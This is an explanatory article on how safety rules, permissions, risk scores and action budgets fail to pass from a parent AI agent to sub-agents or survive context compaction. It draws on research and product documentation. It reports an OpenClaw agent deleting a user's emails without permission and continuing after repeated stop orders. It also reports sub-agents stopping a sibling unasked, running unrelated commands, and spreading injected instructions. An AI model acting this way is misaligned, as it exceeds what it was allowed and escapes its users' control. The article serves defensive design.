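# How safety state should pass from a parent AI agent to its sub-agents

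## How delegation and context resets work

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Agents write code, manage email and maintain online services, and one task can take hours or days. On a long task, an agent (the parent) often hands part of the work to a second agent (a sub-agent), which starts without the parent's conversation. Restrictions the user set in that conversation, such as a ban on emailing outsiders or a limit on how much the agent may delete, can therefore fail to reach the agent that does the emailing or deleting. Researchers have only recently begun to study what should pass from a parent agent to its sub-agents, and most of the work is in preprints from 2026.

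### The loop, the context and the harness

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that most popular coding agents share, using OpenAI's Codex as its main example. The agent starts with a system prompt (fixed instructions about its role and operating rules) and a list of the tools it may call. It adds the user's message and sends all of this to the model as input. If the model's reply contains tool calls, the agent executes them, appends the results to the input and sends it back. When a reply contains no tool calls, the agent shows it to the user and stops. In the paper's example, a user asks for a fix to a type error in a file. The model asks to read the file, patches line 42 and runs the tests, whose output is so long that the input exceeds its limit.

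That list is the agent's context, all the text the model can see when it chooses its next action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex sends the conversation so far with each new call, so the context keeps growing. Every model has a maximum context size, called the context window, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a context window of one million tokens. Text that has dropped out of the context has no influence on the model's next action, however firmly the user stated it.

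The harness is the ordinary software around the model. *ClawVM* (Rafique and Bindschaedler, 2026) compares it to the kernel of an operating system. In this comparison, the context window is the physical memory, which is small and fast, the stored files and transcripts are the disk, and the harness moves material between the two. The harness assembles the text for every model call, and the model's tool calls pass through it before they run. A developer can therefore separately control what the model reads and what happens to its tool calls.

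### One delegation from start to finish

Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for its agent toolkit, describes a typical delegation. The parent calls a tool and passes it the task as text. The harness then starts a new list of messages containing the sub-agent's own system prompt, the task text, the tool definitions and usually the project's instruction file. The list includes none of the parent's conversation or tool results. The sub-agent runs its own loop and may read dozens of files, but only its final message returns to the parent, which may shorten it further before the user reads anything.

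So the parent can pass on what it has learned about this task only in one passage of text, written on the spot. *Sequential subagents*, a set of course slides from UT Austin, treats that passage as a contract with four fields: objective, output, tools and boundaries. In the slides' example, the objective is to find out why a schedule PDF is stale. The output is a cause, evidence by file and line, and one minimal fix. The tools are file reads and searches inside two folders, plus a dry run of the build. The boundaries are that the sub-agent must not redesign the build system and must stop after one testable cause or 12 minutes.

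The parent would have to put a standing rule, an instruction that holds for the whole task, in the boundaries field. If the parent leaves the rule out, the sub-agent receives it only if its system prompt or the project file contains it.

A harness can also copy the parent's context to the sub-agent, an option that Anthropic's toolkit calls a "fork". *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) bases its formal model of such systems on whether a sub-agent inherits all of its parent's memory, a selected part, or none. Full inheritance preserves the rules, but it also copies anything harmful in the parent's context, including a prompt injection (text in a file, web page or message that an agent wrongly takes as an instruction). The copy can also go out of date. If a sub-agent starts at noon and the user corrects the parent at ten past, the correction does not reach the sub-agent unless the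 harness provides a way to send it on.

### Compaction, sub-agents and restarts

Delegation is one of three events that cut an agent off from earlier text. The most common is probably compaction, which happens within a single agent. When the context nears its limit, typically at 90 to 95% of the window according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), the harness prompts the model to summarise its progress and replaces the older history with the summary. *RECAP* (2026) reproduces one such prompt in full, which calls for a handoff summary "for another agent that will resume the original task", with progress, decisions, constraints, remaining steps and critical data. The new context then holds the original task prompt word for word, the summary, and the latest action with its result. Rules in the original prompt are therefore kept, but a rule that the user added halfway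 through is lost unless the model writes it into the summary. Developers cannot easily check the summary in Codex, because its compaction step now returns an encrypted item instead of readable text, as Bolin describes.

Harnesses often keep the full transcript in storage but stop sending it to the model. Going back to it for every compaction would be expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing an 800,000-token history to 100,000 tokens with Claude Fable 5 costs about $13 and takes about 26 minutes for the writing alone. Each compaction therefore starts from the output of the previous one, so it can lose more information but can't recover what earlier ones dropped.

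Compaction also selects what to keep before anyone knows the next question. In one test, Anthropic's compaction service received a record of 15,000 items, with notice that the only later questions would be whether a given item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were close to random guessing and far worse than those from a Bloom filter (a standard compact data structure for such questions) of the same size. The test is harsh, since few agents need to recall 15,000 items, but "has this task already done X?" is the same kind of question.

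Unlike a context reset, starting a sub-agent removes nothing from the parent's context. The sub-agent gets its own context, which is nearly empty at first, and the parent can still supply a missing rule if it notices that the sub-agent lacks it.

After a restart, no running agent holds the old context. Some developers run an agent until it finishes a small piece of work, then restart it with an empty context, and repeat this until the project meets its goal. Geoffrey Huntley popularised this method, which is known as the "Ralph Wiggum" technique. Osmani's *Self-Improving Coding Agents* describes how the agent picks an unfinished item from a to-do list in each round and implements it. The agent's progress is saved in files. LinearB quotes Huntley as saying he works this way "so I never get a compaction event". The full specification is reloaded every round, so any rule in it returns word for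 word, which compaction can't guarantee. A warning from one round reaches the next only if it was written to a file. It may not be safe there either, because each agent is allowed to change the master plan in the version that The Pragmatic Engineer's *What is loop engineering* describes.

Restarts and new sub-agents are both context resets, meaning that a run begins without the earlier context, whereas compaction keeps a summary of it. Delegation can serve the same purpose as compaction. In *Harness as a Language* (2026), an agent near its limit is told to hand all its remaining work to a sub-agent, along with its original instructions, its own history, its predecessor's history and "any state you've been tracking". Systems also combine the two methods. The computer-use agent in *StateAct* (2026) may run for 200 turns, delegates 4.2 times per task on average, and also compacts its own context.

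Developers accept these cuts because a single long context becomes less reliable and eventually runs out of room. Anthropic describes "context rot", in which a model gets worse at recalling what is in its context as the context grows. Sub-agents keep bulky intermediate work out of the parent's context. They also run in parallel, so a style check, a security scan and a test-coverage review together take only as long as the slowest one. The UT Austin slides also emphasize the advantage of a fresh reviewer, which has not read the builder's explanations and has no earlier approval to defend.

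Delegation adds overhead, apart from any safety concerns. *Spine* (2026) examines one stretch of a software migration in which the parent made twelve wait calls and tried fourteen times to create sub-agents, failing three times. A single trace is weak evidence of how common such problems are, but it is a reason not to delegate merely to save context space. The usefulness of context resets also depends on the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as its context filled. Resets fixed this, but Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have the problem, so the resets had become "dead weight".

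### Safety state and the repair case

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an agent to repair a production service that customers are using. The agent may read the code, run tests, write to staging (a separate copy of the service for trials) and deploy the result. It must never alter the customer table. It may take 3 irreversible actions in total and has taken 1. Its risk score is 0.6, and work pauses if the score reaches 0.8.

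These facts are the agent's safety state, the information that decides what it may do next. Safety state has five parts:

- The standing rules, here the ban on altering the customer table.
- The permissions, which cover reading, testing, staging and deployment.
- The risk record, a stored history of past actions, refusals and warnings. Here the score of 0.6 sums it up.
- The remaining budgets. This agent has 2 irreversible actions left.
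- The stop status: whether anyone has paused or halted the work. So far nobody has.

The term is not standard, though others have made similar distinctions. *ElephantAgent* (2026) treats an agent's tool state and memory as the "security-critical subset" of its context. Before each query, guard software computes a cryptographic fingerprint of this subset and compares it with the last authorised one.

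Safety state needs separate treatment because an agent mostly cannot recover it from its environment. *When the harness decides success* (2026) distinguishes information that an agent can look up again from information that it cannot, and argues that the second kind must be carried across a cut. A sub-agent that lacks the contents of a source file can open the file. But the code does not show that changes to the customer table are forbidden, and the database may well accept one. The deployment log may show a release without showing that it used up one of three allowed irreversible actions. A missing prohibition is also harder to notice than a missing file, which tends to cause an error. Without the prohibition, the agent gets no error, and its work may even go more smoothly.

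### Where safety state can sit

The simplest place to keep safety state is the model's context. Codex opens a conversation with a message that describes which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user for permission. Such a message can state any rule that can be put into words, and the model can take the rule into account while it plans, but the message cannot block a command. To do that, Codex runs commands in a restricted area called a sandbox, though Bolin notes that this covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

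The second place to keep state is the harness's memory. *StateAct* keeps its task checklist outside the message history and reinserts it at every turn, so compaction cannot remove it. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), the harness gives the coordinating agent a fresh list of its running sub-agents, background computations and open tasks after each compaction. Neither example concerns safety rules, but the same method would work for a ban or a counter.

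Rafique and Bindschaedler do apply it to rules. Their harness layer pins instructions and constraints, which can be compressed to a structured form but never dropped. In simulated workloads, plain retrieval had a mean of 67.8 memory-management failures per configuration, and the best set-up that practitioners might assemble had 1.5. The harness layer had none, provided the pinned material fitted into the space. The tests drove the memory software directly, so they show that the right text can be present at the right moment, but not whether a model then obeys it.

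An enforcement point is a check, outside both the model and the harness's memory, that every action must pass before it runs. Anthropic's hosted agents have something close to this for credentials. A vault holds the access tokens for outside services, and a proxy fetches them and makes the call, so neither the harness nor the code the model writes handles them. Cai and colleagues propose a more general version, in which a registry records the tools and operations each sub-agent may use when that sub-agent starts, and then permits or denies every call.

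| Place | After compaction | In a new sub-agent | After a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's context | Keeps what the summary or the retained text includes | Holds what the parent or the harness writes in | Holds what the prompt and files supply |
| Harness's memory | Survives | Survives, but has no effect on the sub-agent unless the harness applies it there | Survives if the harness saved it to durable storage |
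| Enforcement point | Survives | Survives, and binds the sub-agent if its actions pass the same check | Survives if its own records are durable |

When a limit has disappeared from an agent's context, only the enforcement point can still hold the agent to it, and only if a program can test the limit. A program can easily test "no writes to the customer table" if every database command goes through the enforcement point, but it can't easily test "do not mislead the engineer on call." The enforcement point also has to connect each action to the right task. If a sub-agent has a new identity with no link to its parent, the enforcement point may treat its work as a new task with a full budget and a clean record.

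### The repair with three sub-agents

The agent now starts sub-agent A to diagnose the fault and sub-agent B to patch and deploy, and B starts sub-agent C. The four agents form a delegation tree. Suppose each sub-agent receives only a task text. C's text comes from B, whose own text came from the parent. According to the UT Austin slides, source links, qualifiers and open questions are the first things lost when one summary feeds another. A qualifier such as "But leave the customer table alone" could therefore be lost before it reaches C. Suppose also that each sub-agent starts its own count of irreversible actions at zero, with the original limit of 3. Together, A, B and C could then take nine, on top of the one already taken. If the risk score also restarted at zero, each sub-agent could add 0.8 before the pause, while the parent can add only 0.2.

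Giving A, B and C everything the parent has does not solve this. A needs to read code and logs but does not need permission to deploy. If a log the parent read contained an injected instruction, a full copy of the parent's context would pass that instruction to all three. Copying a remaining budget of 2 to each agent would also give them 6 in total.

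## What agent software passes to a new sub-agent

Most agent products pass a sub-agent more than the task text but less than a full copy of the parent. The harness fills in a fixed set of fields when it starts the sub-agent. Any other information reaches the sub-agent only if the parent writes it into the task or the sub-agent loads it from a file.

### The spawn record in Zeph

The source code of Zeph (2026), an open-source agent, contains such a record, with a comment on every field. Of the twelve fields, five only describe the sub-agent's surroundings, such as the name of the agent that started it. The other seven affect what the sub-agent may do or how the software supervises it:

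- recent messages from the parent's conversation, up to a set number of turns
- a cancellation token, which links a foreground sub-agent to its parent so that cancelling the parent cancels it too
- the depth in the delegation tree, counted from 0 for the top-level agent
- a starting risk score
- settings for the filter that sanitises some tool output
- a trust cap, the highest trust level the sub-agent may have
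- a tool allowlist, the names of the tools it may call

The record has no field for standing rules or for how many irreversible actions are still allowed. The copied messages can still include a rule, but only if the user stated it recently enough.

A new sub-agent begins at 0.0 unless it is given a starting score. According to the comment on that field, copying the parent's score keeps a spawn from "acting as a free risk reset". In the repair case, sub-agent A would then start at 0.6, but copying does not determine how the scores of several agents should combine.

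The trust cap and the allowlist can only narrow what a sub-agent gets. Zeph gives the sub-agent the lower of its own trust level and the cap. The tools it gets depend on its definition, the file that describes that type of agent. If the definition lists allowed tools, the sub-agent gets only those that are also on the parent's allowlist. If it lists forbidden tools, the sub-agent gets the parent's allowlist minus those. If it has no list, or a kind of list the code doesn't recognise, the sub-agent gets the parent's full allowlist.

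According to an introductory comment, both limits apply "regardless of nesting depth". But according to the comments on the two fields, Zeph does not pass on either limit automatically. When a sub-agent starts its own child, the calling code has to copy both values from the record it received. If it leaves them empty, the grandchild has "no cap" and "unrestricted tool access", apart from whatever its own definition forbids.

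### What sub-agent C would receive

In the repair case, suppose the parent passes sub-agent B an allowlist of four tools, which read files, run tests, write to staging and deploy. B's definition has no tool list, so B gets all four. B then starts C to find out why the patch fails on staging. The company also uses C's type of agent for database maintenance, so C's definition lists the tools that read files and run tests, plus a database console.

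If the code that starts C copies B's allowlist, C gets file reading and test running. If the code leaves the field empty, C also gets the console, which neither B nor the parent could use, and through it the customer table. The trust cap is also missing. The starting score has the same empty default, so C may begin at 0.0 while the parent is at 0.6. Nothing reports an error, because C's own definition allows every call it makes.

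This would be a mistake in ordinary code rather than in the model's behavior, so it would affect every grandchild started that way. Developers could easily test for it by starting a chain of three agents and checking which tools the last one has. The comments describe what whoever writes the calling code must do, but they don't report that anyone has failed to do it.

Part of the difficulty is that an empty field can mean either that the agent is the top-level session, which is unrestricted, or that a programmer forgot to copy the limit. The code falls back to the parent's allowlist when it doesn't recognise a tool list, but it can't apply a similar safeguard to an empty field because it can't distinguish the two cases. A separate value for "top-level, unrestricted" would let the software block any other agent from starting if its limits are missing.

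Correct copying would still not fully protect the customer table, because the allowlist only lists tools and the user's ban is on changing one table. B is allowed to deploy, and a deployment can run a script that changes the database. Either a separate check needs to enforce the ban, or B needs to know about it.

### Four faults in inheritance

In May 2026, Cai and colleagues examined inheritance in OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero, three open-source agent frameworks. They focused on OpenClaw because it is widely used. They assumed that an attacker had already compromised one agent and asked how far the damage could spread through the agents it starts.

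In their model, every sub-agent has one parent, a role and a memory mode: full inheritance, partial inheritance or none, which the paper calls "agent-agnostic". The paper then states three invariants, conditions that a correct system must always satisfy:

- Memory isolation: a sub-agent's memory stays within what its mode allows. If m(a) is the memory of parent a and σ(a,b) is the part it selects for sub-agent b, then m(b) ⊆ m(a) under full inheritance, m(b) ⊆ σ(a,b) under partial inheritance, and m(b) is empty in the agent-agnostic mode.
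- Resource access: a sub-agent can reach only the tools and services authorised for its role, or Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)), where ρ(b) is the role and τ gives the resources that belong to it.
- Termination scope: an agent may stop another only if it has the power to stop agents and is either the other's direct parent or the main agent.

All three are upper limits. A sub-agent with an empty memory satisfies memory isolation in every mode, so C violates none of the limits if it never learns of the ban on the customer table. The model is therefore good at detecting when a sub-agent has received too much, but it doesn't require that any rule reach the sub-agent.

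The researchers ran OpenClaw in a container with largely default settings and found four classes of fault.

Cai and colleagues found the fault in memory inheritance when they gave the main agent a rule and then started a sub-agent for an unrelated job. The sub-agent followed the rule, although they had given it only to the main agent. They conclude that OpenClaw copies the parent's full context to the sub-agent, and point out that if this happens every time a sub-agent starts, one instruction injected into the main agent reaches every descendant. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, the product's documentation from the same month, describes the harness as loading only two project files, AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md. The test does not settle which is right, since a rule that the main agent had saved in one of those files would have produced the same behaviour.

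Resource control was also weak. OpenClaw gave sub-agents every tool except those for managing sessions, whatever their role. In the test, a sub-agent ran system commands unrelated to its task, and the framework neither blocked them nor asked the user. The researchers had switched on command-line access beforehand, so an installation without it would be less exposed.

State also went stale after a sub-agent started. The main agent recorded a shared resource as safe while a sub-agent was changing it, and neither learned what the other had done. The paper argues that a user's correction would likewise fail to reach a running sub-agent, which is the more important case for safety state, but the test did not cover it.

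The last class concerns termination authority. In the test, a sub-agent that was told in plain language to stop a sibling did so without asking their shared parent. The sibling was only tracking a price, but a sub-agent that monitors the others for safety could have been stopped the same way.

Cai and colleagues then repeated the tests with models from five other vendors (MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI) and found the same faults in all five. They take this as evidence that the framework causes the faults and that changing the model brings no real improvement. The result supports this for these models, but the paper gives no success rates, so we can't tell whether some of them resisted more often than others.

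Hermes and Agent Zero did better in some respects. Their sub-agents start from a prepared prompt, so an injected instruction spreads only if the parent includes it in that prompt. They also lack long-lived sub-agents like the one that stopped a sibling. But in both systems, sub-agents that are already running don't learn of later corrections, and neither system assigns tools by role. Cai and colleagues attribute the better results mostly to features these systems lack, and expect each new feature to need its own check.

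The paper proposes a defence for each fault. A registry would serve as an enforcement point. A sub-agent's entry could not change after the sub-agent starts, and a parent could not register anything it does not have itself. A sub-agent would need approval from the shared parent to stop a sibling. Fixed entries would prevent a manipulated sub-agent from gaining tools, but they would also prevent the user from withdrawing a tool through the registry while the sub-agent runs. For memory, the harness would label each segment by sensitivity and pass on only the segments that the sub-agent's role is cleared to see. A shared log would record later withdrawals, and the sub-agent would check it before acting on anything it inherited. The paper explains how each defence would have prevented the fault in the matching test, but doesn't report building the defences or rerunning the tests.

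### What OpenClaw has changed

By September 2026, OpenClaw's rules on tools had become more detailed. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* states that a sub-agent inherits its parent's tool policy and sandbox. OpenClaw can also give different people different tools, and a sub-agent now keeps the limits that applied to whoever was instructing its parent when the sub-agent started. This addresses part of the resource fault, because a person with few permissions can't get more by having the agent delegate. The paper's invariant requires tools to match the sub-agent's role, which these rules don't ensure.

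A sub-agent receives a snapshot of the limits tied to a person. If an operator later tightens those limits, a running sub-agent generally keeps the old version, but current global, agent and sandbox restrictions still apply. For a change to affect running sub-agents, the operator therefore has to make it in the global, agent or sandbox settings.

In May, sub-agents could not start their own sub-agents unless the user enabled it, but the default now allows five layers of nesting. Each agent may have five active children, so the settings in principle allow 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 active descendants, up from five under the earlier default. Only eight run at once by default, but if the harness copied a limit to every agent, the total allowed would still grow with each new agent.

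OpenClaw's handling of credentials has changed little. It loads the agent type's credentials and adds a shared set as a fallback. According to both versions of the documentation, full isolation between agents "is not supported yet".

### Defaults in four products

The table compares Zeph's source code, OpenClaw's documentation, Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* (for the coding agent Claude Code) and OpenAI's *Subagents* (for Codex). "Not documented" means that the official pages on sub-agents do not describe the behavior, though the product may still have it.

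| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw | Zeph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's messages | None, except in a fork, which gets all | Not documented | None, according to the documentation | Recent turns, if the caller supplies them |
| Project rules | CLAUDE.md files, with exceptions | Not documented | AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md (as of May 2026) | No field |
| Permission mode | The parent's, in most cases | The parent's sandbox, and approval choices made during the session | The parent's tool policy and sandbox | The sub-agent's own, within the trust cap and allowlist if the caller supplies them |
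| Credentials | Shares the parent's connections to outside tools | Outside tool servers; other credentials not documented | Shared credentials as a fallback | On request, with grants that expire |
| Risk record | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Starting score, if the caller supplies it |
| Budget for irreversible actions | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | No field |
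| Limits on delegation | 3 layers, 20 sub-agents at once | 1 layer, 6 threads at once | 5 layers, 5 children per agent, 8 running at once | Records the depth |
| Stop signal from the parent | Not documented | Not documented | Reaches all descendants | Reaches foreground sub-agents, if the caller supplies the token |

In the three products other than Zeph, a new sub-agent mostly inherits its parent's permission modes, tool connections and credentials by default, but mostly does not inherit rules stated in conversation, risk records or remaining budgets. It can therefore often do nearly everything its parent can, with less information about what it should avoid.

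The limits on delegation do not make up for a missing action budget. They restrict how many agents run at once or how deeply they nest, so one sub-agent at the first layer can still delete a production database. Claude Code also sets no limit on the total number of agents over a session.

Codex's code shows how it handles the parent's messages more clearly than the official page does. According to *codex source dive subagents*, a third-party reading of that code, the call that starts a sub-agent can copy none of the parent's turns, all of them, or the last few.

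### Passing too little

Claude Code loads the project's CLAUDE.md files into most sub-agents, so a ban written there would reach B and C. The two built-in types for exploring code and planning changes start without these files, and developers can set up their own sub-agents the same way.

Anthropic says it omits the rules because the parent agent still has them when it reads the sub-agent's result, and it advises users to restate any rule that the sub-agent itself must follow. The parent can correct code style at that point, but a sub-agent that changes the customer table will already have done so. The two built-in types cannot use the file-writing and editing tools, which limits the danger, but a developer's own sub-agent may have both.

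To restate a rule, the user also has to know that a hand-off is coming. Claude Code delegates on its own when a task matches a sub-agent's description. Codex originally waited for an explicit request, but according to the third-party guide *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (2026), it now also has a proactive mode that starts sub-agents without an explicit request. The parent's sandbox still applies to these sub-agents, but it enforces only rules that someone has turned into settings.

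Claude Code lets users set some rules that apply to both the main agent and its sub-agents. One is a deny rule in the settings, which blocks a tool or a kind of command. Another is a hook, a script that runs before a tool call and can block it. In Anthropic's example, which is close to the repair case, the script searches each command for words such as UPDATE and DELETE and blocks the command if it finds one. It would catch a direct change to the customer table but could miss one made by a program that the command starts.

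Whether a hook runs also depends on where the user puts it. Hooks in the general settings run for every sub-agent. A project's sub-agent file can also contain hooks, but until the user marks the project's folder as trusted, Claude Code skips them and runs the sub-agent without that restriction, as happens with Zeph's empty field. The only notice is an entry in a debug log.

Agent software is even less likely to pass on the risk record. If the parent's last three attempts to reach the database were refused, that is a reason to watch the next attempt closely. But a sub-agent with a clean record could make that attempt and appear to be trying for the first time. Claude Code's automatic mode reduces this risk by checking the delegated task before the sub-agent starts, but a task description such as "find out why the orders page is slow" doesn't mention the three refusals.

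### Passing too much

Sub-agent A needs to read code and logs. In OpenClaw, it could also fall back on the shared credentials. If those include the deployment key, an instruction hidden in a log could lead A to use it. Zeph comes closer to what A needs, because its sub-agents have to request secrets and any grant expires.

A parent's permission mode can also override a narrower one chosen for its sub-agent. A developer might make A read-only by giving it Claude Code's planning mode. If the main agent is in a mode that accepts file edits automatically, Claude Code ignores that setting and runs A in the main agent's mode. OpenAI describes similar behaviour in Codex, which reapplies permission choices the user made during the session "even if the selected custom agent file sets different defaults". In both products, the sub-agent can get more permissions than its developer intended, though no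 more than its parent has. In Claude Code, removing the editing tools from A's tool list is a safer way to restrict it than choosing a mode.

Claude Code also lets a sub-agent's definition connect it to outside tools that the main agent lacks. This can be sensible because it keeps a powerful tool away from the agent that reads the most untrusted text, though the main agent can still reach the tool indirectly by delegating to that sub-agent. It also breaks the rule Cai and colleagues propose, that a parent can't grant what it doesn't have.

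Approvals can also pass from a sub-agent to its parent. When a background sub-agent in Claude Code asks for permission and the user's answer lasts beyond that one call, the answer applies to the whole session, including the main agent. A user who means to help C finish one test may be giving all four agents the same permission.

A fork passes on the user's rules and any injected instruction together, and Claude Code by default lets its model start one on its own. Copying only the last few turns, as Zeph can, is no better for passing on rules, because users tend to state standing rules at the start of a task, while the latest turns hold whatever the agent has just read. To pass on the rules without the conversation, the harness has to store them separately, not just change how much of the conversation it copies.

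## How standing rules are lost when context is cut

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails without asking. Willison (2026) reproduces one of her posts and a screenshot in which she tells the agent three times to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while it keeps running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. The agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

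Yue blamed compaction. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but she wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process. Her posts are good evidence that she gave the instruction and that the agent broke it, but weaker evidence of the cause. The screenshot shows the agent's commands but not the summary it was working from, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation to her. A lost instruction would not explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop.

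Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether her explanation is plausible. They gave an agent a similar inbox and the same kind of instruction, let the context grow past 100,000 tokens, compacted it, then sent a message such as "continue". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), and in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%).

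When the researchers used the first message after compaction to repeat the instruction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13. In one session they describe, the summary had turned "suggest deletions" into a plan to delete promotional and spam emails. A repeated rule may have less effect when the summary already presents the forbidden action as the task.

### Before and after one compaction

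In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured the same effect across more models and rules. Each test begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then works through a long series of harmless tasks before receiving a request that requires breaking the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks the agent's tool call and counts a violation if the call would have the forbidden effect.

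Chen ran nine such tasks on seven models from different families, under seven conditions, totaling 1,323 episodes. When the rule was still in context, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes. With no rule, they took the forbidden action in 47%, so compaction removed well over half of the rule's effect.

Individual models varied widely around the average. Violation rates after compaction were 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 41% for GPT-5.4-mini and 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed at 4% and GLM-5.1 at 0%. DeepSeek did worse after compaction than with no rule at all (59% against 37%), and Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending request look normal. But each figure comes from 27 episodes, so the gap is about six episodes and could be chance. The evidence for the overall effect is stronger. In a repeat with five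 of the models and twice as many runs per task, compaction raised the violation rate by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

### Why the rule disappears

The simplest explanation is that the summary omits the rule and the agent then acts as if it had never been given. To check this, Chen had a separate model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. There were no violations in the 90 episodes where it did, compared with a violation rate of 38% in the 315 episodes where it didn't. Some of these episodes involved deliberate interference, but a smaller check on ordinary compaction gave nearly the same split (0% and 40%).

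A long context might also have weakened the rule without any summary. Chen tested this on GLM-5.1 by editing the context directly. There were no violations when the rule was visible in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. The violation rate was 60% with a summary that lacked the rule, and it fell to 0% when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. This is strong evidence that the missing text caused the violations, at least for that model, but it doesn't rule out other problems at several hundred thousand tokens.

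Chen then separated the model that writes the summary from the model that acts on it. The table gives violation rates for five organisation-specific rules, with 15 episodes in each cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe in the main test, but it broke the rule in about half of the episodes when it worked from another model's summary. The summariser and the acting model both affect the rate of rule-breaking, but the summariser matters about twice as much. Averaged over the table's rows, changing the summariser moves the rate from 9% to 60%, while changing the acting model moves it from 29% to 55%. The table does not support Chen's stronger conclusion that the summariser drives the failure and the acting model does not. A developer who tests only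 the acting model would miss the larger factor, especially if a cheaper model writes the summaries.

Compaction raised violations of organisation-specific rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on deploying outside one region, by 50 points. It raised violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, by only 6 points. Models learn in training to refuse many requests that would break general norms, so they often refuse even when the rule is gone, but they don't learn that a particular organisation's spending limit is $100. The ban on altering the customer table in the repair case is more like the spending limit, because changing a table is a normal part of repairing a service.

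The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule was stated. In a test with three models, compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory and 33 when it came from a tool's output. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, which the harness kept intact. Most users of a finished product can't edit the system message, so their rules end up in the conversation, where Chen found the largest increase.

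Chen deliberately used short summaries, which affects how well the 30% figure applies to real products. With a 300-word limit, 88% of the rules survived and the violation rate was 7%. With a 15-word limit, 23% survived and the rate was 28%. Repeated compaction raised the violation rate to 78% after four rounds. A method that always keeps the oldest message had no violations, but the rule always came first in these tests. That method wouldn't help with a rule that the user adds halfway through.

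Chen also tested memory components from existing agent toolkits, with DeepSeek as the model and 20 runs for each component. The violation rate was 65% with LangGraph, 95% with LangMem and 100% with an AutoGen component that drops the oldest messages. An attacker who controls text that the agent reads can make the agent even more likely to lose a rule.

### What survives on long tasks

Chen's histories were short and artificial, but *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports on tasks that take hours. The researchers ran OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The agents had to reproduce the results of research papers, rebuild existing programs from scratch, or give small language models further training.

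The researchers measured the loss of rules on the second kind of task, where an agent can run a program but can't read its code. The prompt sets three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. In this set-up, the summary replaces the user's original prompt, which some other harnesses keep word for word, so a rule survives only if the summary restates it. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. The losses add up because each summary builds on the last.

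The models left rules out of their summaries even though the summarisation prompt called for constraints that should persist. The average summary lacked 2.73 of the three rules with GPT-5.3-Codex, 1.76 with GPT-5.4 and 0.51 with Claude Opus 4.6 (Gemini rarely compacted). This difference between models probably explains part of the rise over time, because the GPT models compacted more often and so wrote more of the late summaries.

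The researchers explain that agents can recover most of what compaction removes by rereading their own files, but these rules existed only in the context. Task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were nearly the same whether compaction came early or late, so a developer who looks only at scores wouldn't notice the missing rules.

Records of real coding sessions show the same pattern. From 44 sessions, the researchers extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The summaries that followed kept 81% of them. They dropped 6% of the descriptions of what to build, but 37% of the limits on what the agent could change or do. A ban on altering the customer table is the second kind of constraint.

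Wang and colleagues found that far fewer rules survived, 17% on average. They mostly tested smaller open models and inserted rules into long conversations about other things, which probably explains part of the gap. Rules from real software projects survived somewhat more often, but no summariser kept more than 29% of them. Adding "This is an important constraint" helped a little, raising survival from 24% to 38% when the best open summariser condensed records of agents using tools.

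It is less clear how often a missing rule leads to harm on long tasks. In the program-rebuilding runs, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases after the summary dropped it and in 0.3% after the summary kept it. In the coding sessions, agents violated 29% of dropped constraints that became relevant again and 19% of kept ones. Both differences are in the direction Chen's results suggest, but either could easily be due to chance. In most of the Claude Opus 4.6 runs where the agent broke a rule, it did so before any compaction.

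These results are compatible with Chen's. Chen's tests end with a request for the forbidden action, so they measure what happens when a rule is needed at once. On a real task, the forbidden action may never come up. The risk to the customer table therefore depends on how likely the repair is to involve changing it, which is quite likely if the fault is in the customer data.

### Pinning a rule

Chen proposes "constraint pinning", which preserves rules without relying on the summariser. The harness copies a rule, such as "never alter the customer table", into a separate store that compaction doesn't touch. After every compaction, it inserts the rule word for word into the new context. It also checks at each step that the context still contains the substance of the rule.

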